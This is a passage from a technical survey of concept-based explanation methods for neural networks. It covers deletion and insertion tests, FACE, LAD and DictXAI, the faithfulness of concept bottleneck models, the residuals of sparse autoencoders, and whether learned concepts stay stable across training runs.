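to the score, whatever the other concepts do. The first four rules in the table all give c. RISE gives c/2 plus a constant that is the same for every concept, which leaves the order unchanged. Kůr and colleagues confirmed on ResNet50 that the scores for adding a concept alone, occlusion and gradient times input added up to the rebuilt output, apart from rounding error. This holds for a label's raw score. Turning scores into probabilities brings in the scores of the other labels and makes the calculation nonlinear.

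### Concept deletion and insertion

Researchers compare importance rankings using concept deletion and concept insertion. In deletion, they set the top concept's coefficient to zero, run the head on the rebuilt activations, and repeat with the next concept until none are left. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of output against concepts removed is better. Insertion starts with no concepts and adds the most important first, so a larger area is better. Some papers, including one by Akash and colleagues, score deletion so that higher values are better.

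A third test, μFidelity, removes random groups of concepts. It measures the correlation between the total importance of each group and the drop in the model's output when that group is removed.

Fel and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible results on all three tests at the penultimate layer. The head that follows this layer is linear, so removing a group of concepts lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. Suppose wheel contributes 5 to a "bicycle" score, handlebars contribute 1 and snow contributes −3, for a total of 3. Removing the concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest gives the lowest possible score for each number of concepts removed. Here the order is wheel, handlebars, snow, and the score goes from 3 to −2, then −3, then 0.

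The Sobol index is not among the methods proved optimal. For a linear head, it equals a concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. In this example, the index is 0.71 for wheel, 0.26 for snow and 0.03 for handlebars. Deleting wheel first lowers the score from 3 to −2, but deleting snow next raises it to 1, because snow counts against the label and squaring removes the sign of its contribution. Sobol indices give the best order only if no concept counts strongly against the label.

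If the head is not linear, there may be no order of removing concepts that lowers the output most at every step. Suppose the head takes the larger of the coefficients for "tyre" and "spokes" and adds half the coefficient for "handlebars", and all three coefficients are 1. The output is 1.5. The best single concept to remove is handlebars, which lowers the output to 1. The best pair to remove is tyre and spokes, which lowers it to 0.5, while removing handlebars and either of the others leaves it at 1. A ranking that starts with handlebars therefore cannot be best after two removals. Occlusion gives tyre and spokes a score of zero each, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1.5.

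The optimality result shows only that these methods rank a given set of concepts correctly for a linear head, where anyone can calculate the contributions directly from the weights. The concepts themselves may still be poor.

Fel and colleagues also ran the three tests at four depths of ResNet50, using eight importance methods and ten ImageNet classes. On average, the scores were more faithful at later layers, which they take as a reason to extract concepts from the last layer. But part of this trend follows from the proof, because several of the eight methods must be optimal at the last layer, where the rest of the network is linear. Ranking concepts well at the last layer also doesn't explain how earlier layers formed them.

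### Does the Sobol index rank concepts better than TCAV?

Fel and colleagues compared the two rankings on a ResNet50V2 network, using 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images and repeating the test with five random seeds. Both rankings ordered the same concepts. With the Sobol order, the network's output fell faster in the deletion test and rose faster in the insertion test. The same was true of concepts from PCA and two other factorisation methods, so the advantage does not depend on NMF.

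This is good evidence that the Sobol index orders concepts better than the TCAV score, at least on these tests. It does not show that random scaling or interactions are the reason for the better order. The TCAV score ignores the size of an effect, so almost any measure that includes size has an advantage over it. If the concepts came from the last layer, the TCAV scores would all be 0 or 1 and most of the order would be arbitrary. Deletion also resembles the Sobol calculation, since both reduce coefficients and run the head on the result. Gradient times input would have been a stronger baseline, because it includes size and needs only one gradient calculation per image.

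Deletion and insertion curves can rank only the concepts in the dictionary. Suppose a network recognises horses mainly from a photographer's watermark, which contributes 6 of the 10 units in the score, and the dictionary has no direction for the watermark. The rebuilt activations give a score of 4. Removing "mane" and then "hooves" lowers the score to 0, and the deletion curve looks excellent. Comparing the rebuilt score with the original would show that something is missing, but not what. If two missing concepts have opposite effects, those effects could cancel out, and the comparison might not show that anything is missing.

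The curves are also a poor way to compare dictionaries. If a dictionary has one direction close to the average activation, deleting that direction first would remove most of the output, because it contains a little of every concept. The merged direction for wheel and grass would score well for the same reason, however misleading its name is.

### From a whole class to a single image

A concept can be important for a class but irrelevant to a particular mistake. Attribution in concept space scores concepts for each image, so Fel and colleagues used it to study both classes and individual mistakes. They extracted concepts with NMF at the penultimate layer of ResNet50, scored them with integrated gradients, and identified the most important concept in each image. A concept's prevalence depends on how often it ranks first in an image, and its reliability is the share of those images that the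 network classifies correctly.

For "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked as the most important concept in 90% of the images. When a pile of round yellow objects ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time. The scores also suggested that the network mislabelled an orange as "lemon" because of its peel texture and a cathedral roof as "lemon" because of its wedge shape. Both explanations are plausible. However, low accuracy when a concept ranks first does not prove that the concept causes errors. Piles of yellow fruit may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as the small size of each fruit.

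### Dictionaries built without the model

All these scores depend on a dictionary made from the network's own activations. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) presents DictXAI, which instead uses a dictionary of input patterns, such as pen strokes or heartbeat waveforms, chosen without using the network.

DictXAI first describes an input x as a combination of a few patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, by finding the coefficients α that minimise

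½ ‖x − Σ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|.

The combination never matches the input x exactly, so the method adds the remainder as an extra pattern, d₀. The sum then equals x, and the network's prediction is unchanged. Finally, an ordinary attribution method scores each pattern. Occlusion, for example, gives f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ), the fall in the output when pattern dⱼ is removed from the input.

Scores based on rebuilt activations miss whatever the dictionary leaves out. The leftover pattern helps because it has its own score, and a high score indicates that the network relied on something outside the dictionary. The same approach would work in activation space, where researchers can add the unexplained part of g(x) back before running the head.

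Schnake and colleagues tested DictXAI on handwritten digits. They added a watermark to every training image of a 6, so that networks learned to recognise the mark instead of the digit. They then removed the patterns whose heatmaps overlapped most with the watermark, trained new networks on the cleaned images, and tested them on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class. Across three kinds of watermark, the best results were within 0.7 percentage points of those from networks trained on clean images, after removing 1% to 6% of the patterns. The procedure used a mask showing where the watermark was, so the test shows that the dictionary can separate a known shortcut from the digit, but it doesn't show that the dictionary would help someone discover an unknown one.

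A test on heart recordings came closer to discovery. A network had learned to tell narrow from wide QRS complexes, the sharp spikes in an electrocardiogram, with 95% accuracy. The dictionary held 300,000 waveforms of known width and position. The scores suggested that the network detected wide complexes and output "narrow" whenever it detected none. If so, noise that hid the complexes should shift the output towards "narrow". Moderate noise did this, but extreme noise reversed the effect. The result supports the explanation but does not prove it, since noise could shift the output for other reasons. In practice, a noisy recording could make the network miss an abnormal heartbeat.

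Because the dictionary does not depend on a network, researchers can use the same concepts to compare several networks. CRAFT builds a separate dictionary for each network, so researchers have to match the concepts before comparing them. But fixed pixel patterns suit strokes and waveforms better than objects. Ski trousers vary in colour, shape and position, so no short list of pixel patterns covers them all, whereas a late layer may respond to all of them in a similar way. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that the number of patterns needed can grow exponentially with input size, and that the method does not yet handle raw text or images of varying size.

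## Does a dictionary that reconstructs activations well keep what the model uses?

Importance scores measure how the head responds to reconstructed activations. They are useful only if those activations still contain what the head uses, and a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that they do.

Factorisation minimises squared error, so it keeps the directions in which activations are large or vary a lot. But the head may depend on a direction in which they hardly vary. For example, a dictionary might have room for only one concept when the layer has two channels, where channel 1 responds to snow and channel 2 to a collar. The head's score for "dog" is ten times channel 2's activation, and the network outputs "dog" if the score is above 5 and "wolf" otherwise.

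| Photograph | Snow | Collar | Original score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 (wolf) | 3 (wolf) |
| B | 20 | 1 | 10 (dog) | 6 (dog) |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10 (dog) | 3 (wolf) |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 (wolf) | 6 (dog) |

The best single direction is about (1, 0.03), almost pure snow. It accounts for 99.9% of the activations' squared length, yet two of the four answers are wrong because the rebuilt score depends on the snow. A second concept would fix this example, but a real layer has hundreds or thousands of channels, and a dictionary of 25 concepts has to leave something out. Squared error determines what is left out, regardless of how the head uses it.

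### How far can a small error move the output?

Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, using three errors. Each is a root mean square, which means squaring the differences, averaging them over the inputs and taking the square root. The reconstruction error measures the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error measures the difference between the outputs that the head computes from them. The completeness error measures how far the original output is from the best prediction that any function could make from the coefficients. They satisfy

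completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two activation vectors. For a linear head with one score, L is the Euclidean norm of the weight vector, which is 10 in the example.

One inequality holds because, for every input, the two outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the two activation vectors, and averaging over inputs preserves this bound. The other holds because rebuilding the activations and running the head is one way to predict the output from the coefficients, so the best prediction from the coefficients is at least as accurate.

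In the example, the reconstruction error is 0.524, so the fidelity error can be at most 5.24. It reaches that limit because nearly all of the reconstruction error is in the collar channel, the only one the head uses. The completeness error is still zero, because the coefficients of the four photographs (9.99, 20.01, 10.02 and 19.98) are all different and a lookup table could assign the right score to each. A low completeness error therefore shows that the coefficients contain the information in some form, but not that the head or a person could extract it.

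*FACE* seems to contradict this bound by stating that a low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". It gives the example of a linear head whose scores are multiplied by a fixed number, the gain, before they become probabilities. A large enough gain can turn a reconstruction error, however small, into a big change in the probabilities.

The two statements are compatible. The bound holds for a given network because L is fixed and includes the gain. But L can be any size in other networks, so no reconstruction error is small enough to be safe for all of them. Suppose the network in the example represented a collar as 0.1 instead of 1, and the head multiplied it by 100. The reconstruction error would be ten times smaller and L ten times larger, and the network would still get the same two photographs wrong.

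Kůr and colleagues measured how close real dictionaries come to the limit. They fitted 5, 25 or 50 concepts to a ResNet-50 with five methods, including PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit. After the last convolutional stage it was about a tenth, because errors at different positions partly cancel when the head averages them. These ratios barely changed with the method or the number of concepts. L describes the direction the head magnifies most, but the actual errors were spread over many directions. The wolf example, where almost all of the error affects the output, is therefore much worse than what happened in this network.

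But the errors were still large. The rebuilt score of the predicted class was typically off by about 6, which multiplies or divides that class's odds by about 400 if the other classes' scores stay the same. These dictionaries had at most 50 concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a separate dictionary for each class may do better.

Kůr and colleagues also trained new functions to predict the output from the coefficients. None reduced the error by more than about 9% compared with rebuilding the activations and running the original head. The coefficients therefore seem to lack most of the missing information, although an untried function might recover some of it.

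### Fitting the predictions as well as the activations

FACE changes the factorisation so that it takes the head into account. It looks for non-negative U and W that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q).

Here p stands for the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and q for the probabilities it assigns when the head runs on the rebuilt activations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all labels, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the network gives a photograph 90% for "dog" and 10% for "wolf", and the rebuilt activations give 60% and 40%, the divergence is

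0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. Standard NMF solvers cannot handle the penalty, so FACE updates U and W by gradient descent and sets any negative entries to zero after each step.

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on how much the probabilities change:

sum of |p − q| ≤ √(2 KL).

In the example, the probabilities change by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 in total, which is within the limit of 0.67. The inequality converts whatever divergence the solver reaches into a limit on the change, but it does not guarantee that the divergence is small.

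*FACE* reports an average divergence of 0.22 on ImageNet, which allows an average total change of up to 0.66, or 33 percentage points of probability moved from some labels to others. In separate runs on the same type of network, the divergence was 0.30 and the measured change averaged 0.53, or about 27 percentage points. Checking only the most likely label can miss a change of this size, because that label can stay the same.

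The FACE paper first tested whether a ResNet-34 still predicts the right label when its head runs on reconstructed activations, using images the network had classified correctly. For the class "train" in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions kept the right label. FACE's reconstructions kept it for every image in every class tested. But "train" was an extreme case. When Akash and colleagues later tested CRAFT on 500 ImageNet classes, also with a ResNet-34, 97.6% of predictions stayed the same.

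The developers then compared the methods on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. In their version of the insertion and deletion tests, higher scores are better.

| | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE has the lowest reconstruction error but the highest divergence and the lowest deletion score, while FACE is at the other extreme on all three. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the other two measures here.

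The comparison is weaker evidence that FACE finds the concepts a network uses. The deletion score is the average fall in accuracy as concepts are removed, starting from the accuracy on the full rebuilt activations. If the network labels only 40% of images correctly from those activations, the score cannot exceed 0.4, however well the method ranks its concepts. FACE's penalty favours rebuilt activations that preserve the network's predictions, so FACE optimises something close to what the test measures. The developers also chose λ for each dataset from a range where accuracy and both test scores were high.

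It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. For ImageNet, the developers set λ to 10⁻⁵, a strength at which the penalty had no visible effect on the divergence it penalises. The average divergence they measured was 0.302 at every value they tried from 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is practically absent, to 10⁻⁵.

The solver's starting point, by contrast, had a large effect. For the class "golf", replacing random starting values with ones computed from the activations raised FACE's deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. FACE also had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six combinations of dataset and network. If both methods fit the same matrix, adding a penalty cannot lower the minimum reconstruction error, so some of FACE's advantage probably comes from a better solver or starting point.

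Other results in *FACE* suggest that the penalty matters. Adding a small penalty improved the insertion and deletion scores. Replacing the KL divergence with the squared difference between the raw scores lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824. These results are hard to reconcile with the constant divergence.

Very strong penalties worsened the results on ImageNet and COCO, where insertion and deletion scores dropped sharply once λ reached about 1,000. The divergence, which the penalty is meant to reduce, rose to 1.74 at λ = 10⁵. Giving the divergence more weight could never increase it if the solver always found the best solution, so the solver must have failed to find it at these settings.

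On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the developers used a strong penalty successfully. Their ResNet-34 had only four labels, three for hair colour and one for wearing a hat. FACE matched the model's predictions much more closely than CRAFT, with a divergence of 0.021 compared with 0.110, but its deletion score was only slightly better, at 0.635 compared with 0.604. The developers suggest that removing concepts has less effect when there are so few labels.

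No people took part in these tests, so it is unknown whether the penalty makes concepts easier or harder to understand. For the label "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. The developers conclude that the network relies on facial features. A more direct test would be to change the hair or the face in the photographs and see which change affects the network's answer.

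According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Braun and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in 2024, training sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. FACE tries to preserve both. Without the reconstruction term, the rebuilt activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces and still lead to the same output. The autoencoder could then reproduce the model's predictions without describing how the model computes them.

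### Choosing the names before the directions

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method by Akash and colleagues, starts with names and looks for directions that match them. The usual order, which CRAFT follows, is to find directions first and have people name them afterwards.

For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for "cat". LAD then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. It draws a small red circle at one position of the photograph, asks CLIP how well the marked picture matches each phrase, and repeats this for every position on a grid. The scores form a matrix S, with one row per position and one column per phrase. LAD uses S in place of the coefficients U and solves only for the directions:

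minimise ½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖², with no negative entry in W.

Since S is fixed, this is a least squares problem in which every local minimum is a global minimum. The direction called "pointy ears" is therefore the one that best reconstructed the activations when multiplied by CLIP's scores for "pointy ears". To explain a new photograph, LAD keeps W and computes new coefficients from the network's activations, without using CLIP.

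Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three other methods on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. They also ran a version of LAD in which the solver learns the coefficients. This version is ordinary NMF by position. Accuracy here is the share of predictions that stay the same after reconstruction.

| | Deletion | Insertion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.939 | 0.952 | 99.8% |
| LAD | 0.902 | 0.973 | 100% |
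| CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.918 | 97.6% |
| ICE | 0.545 | 0.907 | 99.7% |
| LAD with learned coefficients | 0.507 | 0.942 | 100% |

LAD had the highest insertion score and FACE the highest deletion score. The pattern was the same on Places365, a dataset of scenes.

The two versions of LAD show that a reconstruction can preserve every prediction without settling which concepts are right. Both versions kept all the labels, but the deletion score was 0.902 with CLIP's coefficients and 0.507 when the solver could set them freely. The second version should also reconstruct the activations at least as well, because the solver could have used CLIP's coefficients. So the dictionary with the higher deletion score probably had the higher reconstruction error.

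Akash and colleagues conclude that the phrases steer the method towards directions that matter for the classification. But a dictionary also does better on the deletion test if it concentrates the evidence in a few concepts. Suppose a label's score is 10, and one dictionary attributes all of it to a single concept while another attributes 2 to each of five concepts. Both account for the score exactly, but deleting the top concept removes the whole score in the first dictionary and only 2 in the second, which may still give the right label after several deletions.

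CLIP's scores could produce such concentration whatever the phrases mean. A small red circle changes a photograph only slightly, so the scores may vary little between positions. A direction fitted to nearly constant coefficients will be close to the average activation, and such a direction does well on deletion whatever phrase it is matched to. Running LAD with phrases from an unrelated class would help test this. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the meaning of the phrases could not be the reason for it.

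LAD's vocabulary also limits what it can reveal. If a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark and the language model never proposes "watermark", LAD cannot name it. The solver still has to reconstruct the activations the watermark causes, so it may fold them into a direction labelled "grassy field" or "brown coat".

LAD's deletion score was 0.954 on photographs of the retina, ahead of FACE's 0.863. On photographs of skin lesions it was only 0.418, though still higher than CRAFT's 0.366 and FACE's 0.254. Most of the skin concepts appeared around the edge of the lesion rather than in the interior, where dermatologists look for signs of disease. Akash and colleagues suggest that removing these concepts had little effect because the evidence inside the lesion remained.

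On a vision transformer, LAD's reconstructions kept 98% of the predictions and the insertion score was 0.98, but the deletion score was 0.02. Akash and colleagues decomposed only the patch tokens and left the class token, from which the head predicts the label, unchanged. The class token contained most of what the head needed, so the model still predicted the same label when they removed every concept. The high accuracy and insertion scores are therefore not evidence that the concepts matter. The concept maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" covered the rocks and water around a crocodile.

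### Are preserved predictions and deletion scores enough?

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that the usual tests overstate how faithful concept explanations are. They object to deletion because setting a coefficient to zero may not remove exactly one concept and may create activations unlike any the network normally produces.

They also criticise the test introduced with ICE, which rebuilds the activations, runs the head and compares the result with the original prediction. This test does not use the importance scores, so it would give the same result even if those scores were completely wrong. It also measures only the correct label's score and whether the top label stays the same. A reconstruction could do well on both and still change the scores of the other labels. FACE's KL divergence covers all labels but does not test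 the importance scores either.

Another objection is that people cannot rebuild 2,048 activations in their heads. Kumar and Ahuja think a test should use only the information a reader gets from the explanation. Their metric, SURF, combines the concept coefficients and importance scores in a simple sum and measures how closely the result matches the network's output for every label. Many methods that produce visually convincing concepts are not faithful by this metric.

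Some of these objections are weaker at the last layer, where Kumar and Ahuja run their tests. A linear head treats unusual activations the same way as ordinary ones. Rebuilding the activations from a linear dictionary and applying such a head also amounts to a weighted sum of the coefficients, so the calculation is no harder to follow than SURF's. But the objection about ignored importance scores applies at any layer, because a dictionary can preserve all the predictions while the explanation built on it ranks the concepts wrongly.

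### Accurate classifiers built on the wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck model can be accurate even if its concepts do not match their names. It first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only that list to choose a label. To convert an existing network into a post-hoc concept bottleneck, engineers keep its encoder, learn a direction for each named concept and train a new head on the concept scores.

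The accuracy of the new head resembles a test of completeness, because it shows whether some function can get the label from the concept scores. It does not test whether the concepts' names are correct. If a layer has two neurons, two different weighted sums of their values are enough to work out both values, whatever the sums are called. Similarly, with enough concepts, the new head can learn to recover the layer's values from the concept scores and classify as well as the original, even if the names are wrong.

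In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether concepts match their names. They used artificial images, each showing one object whose known shape, colour and texture together determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. Besides training a head as usual, they applied a fixed rule that gives the correct class whenever the concept scores are correct. Unlike the trained head, this rule cannot compensate for mislabelled concepts.

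| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained head was nearly perfect, but with Grounding DINO's labels the fixed rule was right only 4% of the time, barely better than the 3% expected from guessing. The average concept accuracy of 85% is misleading because any given concept is absent from most images. A model that always predicted that a concept was absent would usually be right about each concept but could never identify the class.

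Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes. The first is learning a concept from images that look different from those in the task. For instance, a direction learned from abstract striped patterns may not pick out a striped square. They estimated this risk by training a classifier on activations to distinguish the two sets of images. The more easily the classifier could distinguish them, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the task's images.

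The second cause is systematically wrong labels. Random errors largely cancel out in training, which is why a random error rate of 25% did little harm. But if a labelling model applies the label "boat" whenever water is present, the network's direction for "boat" will partly be a direction for water.

This study calls a concept faithful if it matches its human meaning, whether or not the original network uses it. The new head also replaces the original one, so even a perfectly named bottleneck would not show how the original head chose its labels. LAD avoids this problem by keeping the original head, but it takes its concept scores from CLIP, so CLIP's systematic mistakes can affect LAD's directions.

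### What sparse autoencoders leave out

NMF with 25 concepts has only 25 dictionary directions, so it leaves others out. A sparse autoencoder has thousands but can use only a few at a time, so it tends to lose information that is spread thinly over many directions.

Suppose an activation vector contains one strong component of 3 and 100 weak ones of 0.3 each, and the dictionary has a direction for each component, all perpendicular to one another. The weak components together contribute as much squared length as the strong one, 9 units. A TopK autoencoder that keeps ten coefficients will keep the strong component and nine of the weak ones, so it rebuilds only 9% of the weak part, even if the head uses the strong and weak parts equally.

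*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simple cue and a component spread evenly over all the other directions. If the layer has p dimensions and the autoencoder keeps k coefficients, the share of the spread-out component that it recovers is at most of the order of (k log p)/p. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 coefficients, (k log p)/p is about 6.5%. An L1 penalty has a similar effect because it removes components that fall below a threshold.

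The proof assumes perpendicular dictionary directions and a component with no preferred direction. Real activations have more structure, and an autoencoder can learn one direction for a combination of weak components that often occur together. But the result still identifies a bias toward strong components. If a language model's reasoning depended on many small components while a few telltale words produced one strong component, a sparse dictionary would capture the words much better than the reasoning.

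The unexplained part of the activations can be substantial. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for autoencoders with 8,192 concepts, trained on activations from several image and text models. When the number of active concepts rose from 32 to 128, the residual fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for the base version of DINOv2, from 0.28 to 0.20 for the language model Gemma 3 1B, and from 0.19 to 0.13 for bge-base, a small text model. If these are ratios of lengths, the share of squared length left unexplained with 128 active concepts is about 9%, 4% and 2%. If they are ratios of squared lengths, the shares are 30%, 20% and 13%. The paper treats the residuals as small, which is reasonable for showing that the activations are roughly sparse, but this does not show that the model can do without the unexplained part.

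*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct in a layer of the language model Gemma 9B. It divides this error into three parts: error from features that the dictionary does not yet contain, linear error that a linear function of the activations can predict, and the remaining nonlinear error. A large share of the total error was linearly predictable, and so was the error's size. Large and small autoencoders also tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly.

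This regularity suggests that the error is not just noise. Larger dictionaries can add missing features, but they may not reduce the nonlinear part of the error in the same way. The nonlinear error was harder to learn with autoencoders than the linear error, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features of the usual kind. Using autoencoders trained on earlier components of the model reduced both the nonlinear error and the total error.

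The nonlinear error also affected the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, in proportion to the size of the error. Analysing only the named concepts therefore leaves out some information the model uses to make predictions.

DictXAI scores its leftover pattern as an extra concept. Doing the same for the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct would show how much the model relies on that part, but not what it contains.

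## Would another run, dictionary size or model give the same concepts?

Several different dictionaries can do equally well on every test of reconstruction and prediction. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for canvas and one for water, and the head's score for "tent" is the canvas activation minus the water activation. A photograph of a tent beside a lake produces (2, 1), and a photograph of a sailing boat produces (1, 2). Both of these dictionaries rebuild the two photographs exactly, without negative numbers:

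| | Concepts | Lakeside tent | Contributions to "tent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts dictionary | canvas (1, 0) and water (0, 1) | 2 canvas + 1 water | +2 and −1 |
| Scenes dictionary | campsite (2, 1) and sailing (1, 2) | 1 campsite | +1 |

Someone using the parts dictionary would report that the network weighs canvas against water, while someone using the scenes dictionary would report that it recognises a campsite. The rebuilt activations are identical and the score is 1 either way, so no test of reconstruction or prediction can show which report is better. Deleting concepts can't show this either, because removing canvas lowers the score to −1, removing campsite lowers it to 0, and both results are true of this head.

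### When is there only one dictionary?

More varied photographs can rule out a dictionary. A tent in a desert would produce (1, 0), which the scenes dictionary can rebuild only as ⅔ of a campsite minus ⅓ of sailing, and NMF does not allow negative amounts. In general, an exact non-negative factorisation has a single solution, apart from the order and scale of the concepts, if each concept occurs alone in at least one input (separability) and has a channel that no other concept uses.

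Under these conditions, any other exact solution with the same number of concepts has the form U′ = UQ and W′ᵀ = Q⁻¹Wᵀ, where Q is a square matrix that mixes the concepts. Some inputs contain only one concept, so a negative entry in Q would produce a negative entry in U′. Some channels belong to only one concept, so a negative entry in Q⁻¹ would produce a negative entry in W′. Since U′ and W′ can't have negative entries, neither can Q or Q⁻¹, which means Q can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

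The parts dictionary fails the condition on inputs because neither photograph shows canvas alone, and the scenes dictionary fails the condition on channels. The four crops that illustrated CRAFT satisfy both conditions, so "wheel" and "grass" were the only possible concepts there. In a real layer, cropping makes it more likely that a concept occurs alone somewhere, but a channel that responds to only one concept is unlikely in a network where the same neuron can respond to both cat faces and car fronts. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a real layer may still have a unique factorisation, but we can't assume that it does.

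Sparse autoencoders have a further problem. In the earlier gravel example, one activation vector had two different descriptions even though the dictionary was fixed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the condition that sparse coding theory uses to exclude such cases:

(1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖uWᵀ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u‖²

for every list of coefficients u with few non-zero entries, where δ is a small number. Roughly, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular. If two sparse lists rebuilt the same activations, their difference would be a non-zero list that the dictionary turns into zero, and the left-hand inequality forbids that.

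Nobody can check this condition in full, because with 4,096 concepts and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible groups. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two autoencoders that meet this weaker condition must have nearly the same directions and coefficients if both reconstruct well and the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Two concepts that always appear together, for example, would violate the last requirement.

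They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different concepts for the same input. A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation of a single prediction, because that explanation consists of the coefficients the encoder assigns to the concepts.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites other theoretical work on what sparse autoencoders can recover. Klindt and colleagues (2026) identify limits to concept recovery, and Cui and colleagues (2026) trace one such limit to features that are not sparse enough. Tang and colleagues (2025) study non-identifiability and spurious partial minima, which are poor solutions that training cannot improve by adjusting one group of parameters at a time.

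### Changing only the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so the simplest check is to train it again from different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They paired the concepts of two runs one to one so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. A concept counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

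Two runs on the small language model Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 concepts, shared 42% of them. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 concepts, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's concepts appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active concepts per input reduced it. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty had more overlap between runs than TopK autoencoders.

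The concepts that failed to reappear were often easy to name. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the concept was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often not in English. Being easy to name is therefore not evidence that a concept would appear in a second run.

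Instability between runs may matter less if the unstable concepts have little effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 concepts, and counted how many of the other runs contained a close match for each concept. About 52% of concepts reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser, since it compared only decoder directions and let several concepts match the same concept in another run.

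The unstable concepts were active less often, and their descriptions tended to be about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for their rarity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable concepts for every stable one. Removing the unstable concepts still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. This suggests that unstable concepts matter less on average, but because the samples were random, a few could still matter a great deal for particular inputs.

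With more training, the share of unstable concepts levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues think many of these concepts are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. For example, the three directions that can rebuild the circle of weekdays would work just as well if they were all rotated by 40 degrees within their plane. Two runs could therefore find the same plane but none of the same directions.

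Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the directions of unstable concepts from one run also accounted well for those from another. But the region they covered amounted to about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so overlap between runs is less striking there than in a plane. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable concept.

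Nelson and colleagues compared both the directions and the coefficients across runs, using TopK autoencoders with 4,096 concepts, 40 of them active at a time. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81 for Pythia-160M and 0.84 for DINOv2, but the sets of active concepts agreed less. The number of concepts active in both runs, divided by the number active in either, was 0.40 for Pythia-160M and 0.52 for DINOv2. Two runs with similar dictionaries would therefore share only about 23 (Pythia-160M) or 27 (DINOv2) of the 40 active concepts when used to explain the same input.

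### Can training make the dictionary stable?

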